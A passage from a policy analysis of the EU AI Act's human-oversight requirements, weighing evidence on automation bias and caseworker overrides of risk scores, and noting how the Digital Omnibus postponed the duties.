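| Instructions for use that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | Provider | Descriptions of specific failures can help people choose when to override. A general accuracy rate mostly raises or lowers reliance across the board. |
| A design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output and override it | Provider | A warning about automation errors reduced one kind of error in Skitka's experiment and not the other. Judging first had small or short-lived benefits. |
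| Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | Allegheny's screeners, who could open the original records, often corrected scores that were too low. No trial has isolated the effect of competence or authority. |

Article 14, on human oversight, names automation bias and describes it as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. It treats the problem largely as a lack of awareness, yet raising awareness has some of the weakest evidence of any remedy. The requirement to give overseers authority and support comes closer to addressing workload and blame, but its effect will depend on how agencies and regulators interpret it.

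The Act does not specify whether staff should record a judgement before they see the output, whether accepting a score should take as much paperwork as rejecting it, or how long a review should last. It also does not limit over-reliance or prescribe a way to measure it. An agency might therefore try to comply with a training session and an override button that its caseworkers rarely have time to use. The Act sensibly does not prescribe a particular screen design, given how mixed the evidence is. A duty to measure how often staff catch known errors would be easier to defend, because it would apply to any design and show whether the oversight was working.

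These duties were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including public services and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay leaves people without these protections for longer. It also gives agencies time, before they choose a form of oversight, to run a seeded audit or to randomise which caseworkers judge a case before seeing the score.
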